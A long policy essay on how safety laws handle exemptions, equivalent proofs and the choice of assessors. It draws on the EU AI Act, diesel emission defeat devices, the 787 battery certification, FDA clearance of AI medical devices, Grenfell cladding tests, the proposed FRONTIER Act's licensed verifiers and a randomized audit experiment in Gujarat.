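| "A preparatory task" | Translating a foreign school certificate |

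A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that the four conditions are a complete list, so a provider cannot claim an exemption just because its system seems harmless.

The essay-marking system's suggested marks would be unlikely to count as "preparatory", even though an examiner confirms each one. The Act's explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that a preparatory task should have a "very low" possible impact on the assessment that follows. If examiners accept nearly every suggested mark, the system effectively decides the result.

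The provider could instead divide the system into separate modules for extracting arguments, checking grammar and calculating a score, and claim that each performs a narrow task. The law firm William Fry reports that the draft guidelines would treat modules as one system if they together influence a high-risk decision.

Providers of general chatbots may try to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this "insufficient" if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

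Nobody has to approve an exemption in advance. The law firm Freshfields says providers can "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. They must document their reasoning before release, give it to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database.

In 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for these systems. The final Digital Omnibus kept the duty but reduced what providers must disclose, according to EUR-Lex. Providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system. They also no longer have to submit what the original annex, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, called a "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, so the public cannot see why a company calls its system "preparatory". The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what providers must still disclose, including their contact details, the system's name, purpose and status,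 and the condition they rely on for the exemption.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the legislature wanted to make it cheaper and more proportionate. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they have to choose which providers to ask, and the deleted summaries would have helped them spot weak claims.

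Suppose full compliance costs a provider €200,000, and falsely claiming the exemption brings a €1 million fine if an authority discovers it. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected fine is €250,000, so complying is cheaper. If the shorter registration lowers that chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to €100,000, and the false claim is cheaper. These numbers are invented, but the Act does provide for fines when a provider misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

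The Commission must delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Without the summaries, it will have to collect more of that evidence itself.

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk rules for products. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, and the provider determines the system's purpose. But the exception does not apply if the system's failure would endanger health or safety. William Fry gives an example from the draft guidelines. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently counts as a safety component, even if its provider describes it as an energy saver, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

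### The engine-protection exception

The EU's ban on devices that weaken a car's emission controls shows how long a dispute over an exception can last. The ban, in a 2007 regulation, covers any design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and makes the controls less effective in normal driving, unless the device is necessary for "protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation.

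Many diesel cars reduce nitrogen oxides by sending some exhaust gas back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature. Especially in cold weather, this also leaves deposits that can clog parts. Carmakers therefore programmed engines to recirculate less gas outside a certain temperature range, and argued that this protected the engine. The official laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C, so a car could run its emission controls fully in the test and reduce them on an ordinary winter day.

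After Volkswagen admitted using software that recognized the test, a German government inquiry examined other diesel cars. In 2016 it reported that cars from several manufacturers reduced emission control at certain temperatures. The inquiry doubted that engine protection justified all of these settings, but the law did not specify what counted as engine damage. Carmakers agreed to recall about 630,000 cars voluntarily.

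The Court of Justice began to narrow the exception in December 2020, in case C-693/18, which concerned software that recognized the official test. The court held that the exception covers only sudden damage, not the clogging and ageing that come with normal use. Every engine wears out, so under the carmakers' reading almost any diesel car could have qualified.

Case C-128/20, decided in July 2022, concerned an update that Volkswagen had installed to replace its illegal software. The German authority had approved the update, but it kept exhaust recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 meters. The court pointed out that Europeans normally drive in colder weather than that. In this and two related judgments, it set three limits on the exception:

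- The device must prevent an immediate risk to the engine that is serious enough to create a specific danger while someone is driving.
- No other technical solution can have been available when the authorities approved the car.
- A device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal conditions cannot qualify, even if it protects the engine.

The third limit is the easiest to check because an authority can compare the temperature settings with weather records without settling an engineering dispute about deposits.

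Later rulings made the limits easier to enforce. In November 2022 the Court of Justice held that environmental groups must be able to challenge a car's approval in national courts. In February 2023 a German court ruled that the authority should not have approved the update for an older Volkswagen Golf. In March 2023 the Court of Justice held that the rules also protect individual buyers, even when the carmaker was only negligent. Germany's highest civil court set compensation at 5% to 15% of the purchase price, or €1,500 to €4,500 for a €30,000 car, and required the carmaker to prove that the exception applied.

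The judgments came in 2022, fifteen years after the regulation, and the cars sold in between had already polluted the air. The Commission's draft guidelines on AI may shorten this process, because they call for a narrow reading of the exemptions before the high-risk rules apply. But a provider that disagrees can still claim an exemption and wait for a court to decide.

### The case for exceptions

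Small companies have the strongest claim to an exemption, because much of the cost of testing does not depend on a company's size. A $5 million testing program would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and 50% for a company with $10 million. Exempting small companies also lets regulators concentrate on the companies most likely to build dangerous models.

The EU mostly reduces paperwork for small companies instead of waiving requirements, because they can release dangerous models too. Under the Omnibus, smaller providers may submit simplified technical documentation and run simpler quality management systems, but their AI systems must provide the same level of protection.

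Researchers need exceptions because they often have to build and study a system before anyone knows how to test it properly, and a full assessment of every experiment would slow the work that leads to better tests. The AI Act excludes systems developed for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" means that a provider cannot exempt a commercial product just because researchers also use it.

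The AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, leaving governments to decide how to test them. Security can justify keeping test results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helped design a weapon could help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason for not testing at all.

Legislators cannot foresee every emergency. During an epidemic, a hospital might need a diagnostic system before its provider can finish the conformity assessment, and waiting could cause more deaths than using an imperfect system would.

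### Designs that limit abuse

Legislators can limit abuse of an exception by wording it narrowly, making claimants prove they qualify, requiring advance approval, publishing claims or setting an expiry date. These safeguards take effect at different times.

| Design | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow wording | Engine protection since 2022 | Companies may use a broader reading until a court rejects it |
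| Burden of proof on the claimant | A general-purpose model above the EU's computing threshold | The claimant knows more than the regulator |
| Prior approval | Emergency use under the AI Act | Approval takes time and staff |
| Public register | Systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Someone has to read the entries and question them |
| Expiry date | Older high-risk systems for public authorities | Legislators can postpone it |

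The AI Act places the burden of proof differently in its two main parts. The provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations must convince the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk if it wants an exemption. The provider of an essay-marking system can decide for itself that the system is not high-risk, and has to justify that decision only if an authority later asks for its reasoning.

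Under the Act's emergency exception, an authority may allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. In urgent cases the police may start using a system without permission, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results.

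Prior approval would have helped with diesel cars only if officials had known what to look for. Authorities approved each model before sale, but for years carmakers did not have to describe their temperature settings in detail. Since 2016, EU rules have required carmakers to disclose and justify these settings when they apply for approval. An approval based on incomplete information may make an exception harder to challenge, because the company can point to the official decision.

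Expiry dates limit the damage from an exception that turns out to be too broad. The EU exempts high-risk systems released before its rules apply. This exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for systems meant for use by public authorities, but has no fixed end date for other systems. The essay-marking system would therefore face a deadline if its provider designed it for public universities that count as public authorities, but might never face one if the provider designed it only for private universities.

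The exclusion for public information in SB 53 and the federal bill has few of these safeguards. Legislators could improve it without requiring approval for every test. If a developer leaves out a question because the answer is public, the law could require it to record where the whole answer appears, so that an assessor can compare that answer with the model's output.

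## Equivalents: when another proof is accepted instead

An equivalent replaces a required test with another proof that someone judges to be as good, as when a provider under the EU AI Act departs from the technical standards, whereas an exception removes the test altogether. Safety laws need to allow equivalents because a test written for one technology may make no sense for the next. But if whoever approves the other proof is lenient or poorly informed, a developer can replace the required test with a weaker proof and still get official approval.

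### How aviation law handles new designs

Before an airline can fly a new American airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* gives the FAA two ways to handle designs that don't fit the ordinary rules. If the rules are inadequate for a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra legal requirements for that model. If the design breaks an existing rule, the FAA can approve the design when other factors "provide an equivalent level of safety".

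Suppose a rule requires a fuel gauge that works without electricity, and a manufacturer wants only electronic displays. The manufacturer might offer two displays with separate power supplies and ask the FAA to find them equivalent to the required gauge. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the manufacturer supplies the data, a local FAA office prepares the case, and a separate FAA office has to approve it before the agency issues the certificate. The FAA then publishes a memorandum that names the rule, describes the features that compensate for not meeting it, and explains why they are enough. Outsiders can read the reasons only after the decision, because the FAA keeps its working papers confidential while an issue is open.

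Special conditions are more public, since the FAA usually publishes a draft for comment. But they may specify only what must be true of the aircraft. The manufacturer then proposes the tests in a certification plan, which the FAA approves without public comment.

### Nine conditions for the 787's batteries

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that its new 787 would use large lithium-ion batteries. The existing battery rules dated from 1965 and were expanded in the late 1970s after a series of fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion cells are more prone to thermal runaway, in which heat sets off reactions that release more heat, and they can contain a flammable liquid.

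The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for these batteries. Under condition 2, the most important here, the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others covered toxic gases, leaks, charging and warnings to the crew. None of the nine named a test. The pilots' union asked for a guaranteed way to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA answered that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and issued them unchanged.

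*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, describes how Boeing showed that it complied. Small defects inside a cell can cause a short circuit, which can start thermal runaway. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, simulated such a short circuit by driving a steel nail through one of the eight cells in a prototype battery. The damaged cell heated up and gave off smoke. The neighboring cells got warmer but released no gas.

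Boeing concluded that a short circuit would never spread beyond one cell, so its certification plan did not include a short-circuit test. GS Yuasa's trial was a development test that the FAA had not required. Boeing, GS Yuasa and the contractor between them said there had been other nail tests of the whole battery, but investigators found no record of any.

The FAA approved the plan in January 2007, three months before it published the draft conditions. So by the time the pilots commented on the legal requirement, the FAA had already accepted the tests for it, although it could still have asked for changes.

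Boeing and the FAA also read condition 2 narrowly. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), their representatives testified that they had applied it only to failures that produced both smoke and fire, and had believed that only overcharging could cause such failures.

Boeing estimated that a cell would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours, based on some 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Investigators found no documented comparison of the conditions in a factory or power system with those in an airliner.

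On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after another battery failed, and the FAA grounded the American fleet. The world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by then. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been less than one in 10,000.

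### What the nail test missed

Investigators in both countries repeated the nail test with different settings. GS Yuasa had tested a battery at roughly the temperature of a normal flight, without the wire that connects the battery case to the aircraft's electrical ground. Japan's transport safety board emphasized that wire in JTSB (2014) because thermal runaway occurred only when it was connected. The NTSB report gives the temperatures.

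| Nail test | Ground wire | Temperature | Did the failure spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | No |
| American investigators | Yes | 11–14°C | No |
| American investigators | No | 70°C | Yes, to all of them |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |

The same kind of battery passed three of these six tests and failed the other three. The batteries were approved for use at up to 70°C, but they failed every test at that temperature. A single trial at a mild temperature could not support a claim about all operating conditions, especially when the prototype tested differed from the final design.

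Nothing in the American reports suggests that Boeing chose the settings so that the battery would pass. GS Yuasa ran the trial to learn how the battery behaved, and Boeing later relied on it for a much broader claim. The reviewers had little chance to notice this because Boeing's safety assessment did not state the assumption that a failure would stay within one cell, and no document linked each special condition to the evidence that it had been met.

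By 2000, researchers on a US government electric-car program had already found that an internal short circuit could cause a fire and might spread between cells. The NTSB accepted that the FAA has to rely on manufacturers' expertise, but thought outside specialists might have told the FAA that a short-circuit test was necessary. It recommended a panel of independent experts for new technology, and tests of the battery as installed on the aircraft, under worst-case conditions. It later added that manufacturers should justify their main assumptions and trace each special condition to its proof.

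Boeing changed the battery and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. This repair did not depend on predicting how a failure would start. French investigators pointed out that nobody had established what caused the original short circuit, so a design that could survive one was safer than another argument that one would not happen.

The FAA still writes special conditions. Its 2026 *Special Conditions* for lithium batteries that Honeywell is installing in Boeing 757s is numbered 25-889. The set for the 787 was 25-359, which suggests the agency has issued about 500 sets for large aircraft since 2007.

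### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

American law lets most medical devices reach the market by comparison with older ones. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device without a predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective, while the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

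The FDA authorized nearly all the AI devices on its list through the 510(k) pathway, which compares a new device with one already legally on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study that counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices on the list up to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 had 510(k) clearance. *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, by the software company IntuitionLabs, counts 1,614 entries as of September 5, 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA warns that its list is incomplete.

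As with small updates to an AI model, a chain of comparisons can hide a gradual change. Suppose the original device detects 90% of tumors, and a new device counts as equivalent if it detects at most 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate. If s is the original rate, d the permitted difference and n the number of generations, the rate can fall to

s − nd.

If each new device could score 2 points below its predicate (the earlier device it is compared with), a score of 90% could fall to 90 − 5 × 2 = 80% after five generations. It would stay at 88% or above if the FDA compared each device with the original. The FDA does not apply a general 2-point allowance, and newer devices are often better than their predicates. But a chain can also start from weak evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* warns that many predicates were never properly tested on patients.

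### What testing the AI devices showed

Public records often contain little information about how manufacturers tested these devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the devices, while another quarter were reported to have had none. Most studies used existing patient records, and only 2% were randomized trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and a quarter addressed age groups.

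*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median size given was 300. An assessment of bias was reported for 8.7%.

A sample of 300 patients can include too few with the disease to measure a device's detection rate precisely. If 30 have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The result is therefore compatible with a device that misses a quarter of cases.

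Studies of patient outcomes are even rarer, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates. Not every device needs such a study. Software that measures the size of a heart chamber, for example, can reasonably be compared with experts' measurements on stored scans. The case for a trial is stronger when software changes which patients doctors treat.

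Recalls offer a partial check on these decisions. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched the FDA's list to its recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events. About 43% of these events came within a year of clearance. The most common cause overall was diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

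This does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls. People have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, and many recalls end with a software update. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites an earlier finding that most recalls of high-risk devices involved the 510(k) route. A similar finding for AI devices would mean little by itself, because if 96% of them use that route, about 96% of recalls should involve it even if it is no worse than the others.

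In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance asking manufacturers of AI devices for more detail about their test data and their devices' performance in different patient groups. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, so some programs that give a single recommendation can now be sold without clearance. Neither document changed the legal test of substantial equivalence.

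### Fire tests and desktop studies before Grenfell

On June 14, 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with panels of two thin aluminum sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". This was a functional requirement, which described the result and left the method open. For buildings over 18 meters tall, official guidance offered two main ways to meet it. A builder could use insulation that hardly burns and panels whose surface met a rating called Class 0. Or the builder could set fire to a full-size model of the whole wall, under a standard called BS 8414, and show that the flames did not spread too far.

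From 2014, industry guidance also described a desktop study, in which a specialist used earlier fire tests to predict whether an untested wall would pass. A full-scale test is expensive, and changing one bracket or the panel color hardly justifies a new one. But predictions become unreliable for larger changes. In government tests after the fire, a panel with a fire-retardant core passed when the insulation behind it was stone wool and failed when it was plastic foam. A specialist who had seen only the first result could easily have approved the second wall.

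The Class 0 route had a different weakness. The rating came from small tests, mainly of the surface, so a panel could earn it with an aluminum facing despite the plastic inside. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large test for the government. The government did not publish the result, and Class 0 stayed in the guidance.

### The Inquiry's findings on testing and marketing

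The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. It described the conduct of three companies in detail.

Celotex made most of Grenfell Tower's insulation. A wall containing it failed a full-scale fire test in early 2014. For a second test that May, the company added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation for tall buildings. The Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that ran the test, had been complicit.

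Kingspan, whose insulation was also on the tower in small amounts, relied for years on a 2005 test of one wall. It claimed the result showed that its product suited tall buildings in general, although a BS 8414 result applies only to the wall tested. Later tests of walls with the current version of the product were disastrous, but Kingspan kept selling it.

The refurbishment used panels made by Arconic and folded into box shapes called cassettes. Arconic's own tests had shown that cassettes burned much worse than panels riveted flat. The Inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of this danger. Arconic did not give the cassette results to the private body that certified the panels.

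The Inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the wall materials thought someone else was responsible for their safety. It did not blame the fire on a desktop study. Having several routes to compliance made it easier to leave safety to others, because a designer could see a Class 0 rating on one product and a BS 8414 pass on another and assume the combination complied. Celotex's successful test had used cement-based panels, so it did not show how the company's insulation would perform behind polyethylene.

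### A fixed material class

In December 2018 the government removed the choice for new residential buildings with a floor at least 18 meters above the ground. Most materials in their external walls must now reach class A2-s1, d0 or A1, the two best European ratings for reaction to fire. A builder can no longer use a full-scale test or a desktop study to justify a material with a lower rating. The rule also covers hospitals, care homes, student housing and, since December 2022, hotels.

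The fixed class is easier to check, because an inspector can look up each material without judging how the whole wall would behave. It also rules out some walls that might be safe. Structural timber can't reach the required class, so architects can't use it in these external walls even if the complete wall would pass a full-scale test. The regulations exempt parts such as seals and window frames, for which suitable materials may not exist. A building just under 18 meters can still use the older routes, although the fire risk to its residents is much the same.

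### The case for accepting equivalents

A fixed class works for walls because builders have used noncombustible materials for centuries. Boeing had no such option if it wanted lithium-ion batteries, and no established test for them either. When the NTSB compared three ways of starting a short circuit in a single cell, the peak temperature at the same point on the case ranged from about 240°C to 375°C. Experts still disagreed in 2014 about which method best imitated a real failure. If the FAA had written a test into law in 2007, it might well have chosen the nail test that the battery passed.

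Frontier AI is closer to the battery example than to the wall example. Suppose a law requires the 80 hacking problems from the earlier example, and a developer builds a system in which hundreds of agents work together. The official software can run only one agent at a time, so requiring it would produce a reassuring score without testing how the agents perform together. A different proof could be much more demanding, but the regulator would need grounds for accepting it.

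### Who approves, and what they get to see

| | Aircraft | 510(k) devices | English external walls before the 2018 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the proof | The FAA, partly through authorized staff at the manufacturer | The FDA | The local council or a private inspector hired by the builder |
| What the new design must match | The level of safety in the existing rules | A predicate that the manufacturer picks | A functional requirement, often judged from tests of other walls |
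| What the public can read | Special conditions and the reasons for equivalent-safety findings | A summary, often without details of the studies | Usually nothing about a desktop study |
| Failed tests | The applicant submits the reports "necessary to show" compliance | The applicant must state that it has left out no material fact | Manufacturers had no general duty to publish them |

Government approval helps but is not enough, since both the 787 battery and the AI devices had it. An official who sees only evidence the applicant selected may approve a weak equivalent in good faith. Publishing the reasons gives others a chance to object, as battery researchers might have done if they had read in 2007 that a single nail test was the basis for ruling out a spreading fire. For this to work, the reasons have to be published before approval and include the test settings.

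A failed test can reverse what a successful one implies about safety. Suppose a safe wall passes a fire test 90% of the time and an unsafe wall passes 20% of the time. A single pass is then 4.5 times as likely from a safe wall (0.9 / 0.2). But if the regulator learns that the wall failed once before it passed, the probability of those two results is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a safe wall and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for an unsafe one, so they are almost twice as likely from an unsafe wall.

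A failure counts for less if the manufacturer fixed the fault before the next test. The regulator can judge that only if it knows what changed, and in Celotex's case the report omitted the change. The Grenfell Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product they want certified, and that each certificate include all the test results supporting it. An AI law could require the same of a developer that offers its own proof, including the runs its model failed and the token budget for each.

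## Who chooses and runs the test: developer, hired assessor or government

Boeing, Celotex and many makers of AI medical devices chose the tests that regulators or certifiers later relied on. A law can give that choice to an outside assessor or a government agency instead. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress, federally licensed private assessors would choose the tests for the largest AI developers, but each developer would choose its own assessor. An experiment with pollution audits in India measured what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and how much it can help to give auditors better incentives.

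### A legal requirement that weighs benefits against risk

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. Developers above its highest revenue and spending thresholds would each have to hire an "independent verification organization" (verifier).

The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and protective measures reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. California's SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

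On the simplest reading, a model is acceptable if

B > p × L,

where B is the value of its expected benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the harm that a catastrophe would do. Suppose the benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model is then acceptable if the probability is below 5%. If the benefits were worth $200 billion, the probability could be almost 20%. The definition sets no upper limit on risk, so a very useful model may be very dangerous and still comply.

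The definition also does not require every worthwhile precaution. At a probability of 4%, the expected harm is $40 billion and the first model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the probability to 1% would reduce the expected harm by $30 billion, but the definition alone would not require the developer to add it.

Nobody can measure p precisely. In the $50 billion example, a verifier that estimated 3% would accept the model and one that estimated 8% would reject it, even if both had run the same tests. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count. A developer's customers may gain most from a model, while people who never use it share the risk.

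### Verifiers that propose their own tests

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must set out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it wants to use, and how it would keep them up to date and prescribe corrections. The Under Secretary may grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for assessments and for developers' frameworks.

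In the earlier example of the 80 hacking problems, the developer could still run its own test and set its own 10% limit. But the verifier could reject that test as inadequate, use harder problems or allow 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2 million. The verifier would have to follow its approved plan, so its freedom would depend on how specific the Under Secretary required that plan to be. A plan that committed it only to "appropriate" testing effort would leave the same gap as a vague framework.

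The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes this system, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods while the legal requirement stays the same. Its staff developed the idea a decade ago, according to one of them in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed methods in a statute. But competition improves tests only if developers prefer a rigorous verifier, and a developer with a risky model might prefer a lenient one.

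A verifier would report at least every six months, describing its methods, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier would then say whether it considers the response adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

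A bad report would not by itself stop a release. The bill requires the developer to respond to the report's recommendations but does not directly require it to carry them out, although the Under Secretary's regulations could. Reports are also due on fixed dates rather than at each model's release, so a developer could release a new model months before the next report. If the verifier determined that a change in the model had invalidated its earlier approval, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

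This system is weaker than one that makes certification a condition of release. Only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could stop a dangerous model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

### A separate audit of whether developers keep their promises

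The bill also provides for a yearly compliance audit, which is similar to the one in Illinois law but covers more developers. The auditor checks only whether a company has substantially complied with its own framework, so a company that promised a weak test and ran it would pass, even though a verifier could reject that test.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from June 2026, gave verifiers both jobs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Separating the jobs makes it harder to present a compliance report as proof that a model is safe.

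The bill also sets different financial rules for the two jobs. It forbids a developer to make a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. It has no such clause for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Verifiers have more discretion, so a fee that depended on the result could distort their work more.

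### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has a 20% chance of accepting a certain inadequate framework. If their judgments are independent, a verifier drawn at random accepts it 20% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five would accept it is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%,

and a developer that knows the verifiers' methods may be able to find that one. None of the verifiers has to be dishonest for this to happen.

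The bill limits such shopping mainly through the verifier's license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, loses its independence or keeps using methods that technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models that the organization verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

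That last rule gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but someone first has to notice the failure. If a lenient verifier approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 90% chance that it causes none for ten years. The Under Secretary could look for failures by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill doesn't require such checks at any fixed rate or require a different verifier to carry them out.

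The bill does not prevent a developer from replacing its verifier after a critical report. The Under Secretary would already have the report and could ask questions, which might deter an obvious switch. A developer that chose a lenient verifier at the start would attract less attention.

A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless the victim proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a single catastrophe could bankrupt a verifier, and few organizations might apply for a license. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so the threat of losing the license has to be the main deterrent.

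California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have given developers a stronger motive to look for a lenient certifier. Under its original version, the state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A certificate from a lenient organization would have provided the same defense as one from a strict organization. The FRONTIER Act does not offer developers this defense.

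Utah representative Doug Fiefia said state lawmakers are also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

### The Gujarat experiment

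*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best experimental evidence on paying assessors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator.

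The system already had several safeguards like those in the FRONTIER Act. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. They also could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a limit the American bill lacks.

Even so, low prices suggested that some auditors were not taking measurements. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

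In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system, and the other got a new one for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
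- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some factories under the old system, which showed how far auditors' reports differed from actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
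| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. A report just below the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it, showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution when the researchers assigned and paid them, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

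Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its toughest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit, so those just above it had less reason to clean up.

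Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not assigned it at random. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the reform might work less well over time if auditors began to collude with the engineers who checked them.

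Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, software now matches auditors with factories, so neither officials nor auditors can choose the pairings.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Congress could have the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a fund that developers finance. This would probably mean changing the FRONTIER Act, which requires each developer to "retain" a verifier. Regular re-checks would be easier to add because the Under Secretary could already order extra assessments.

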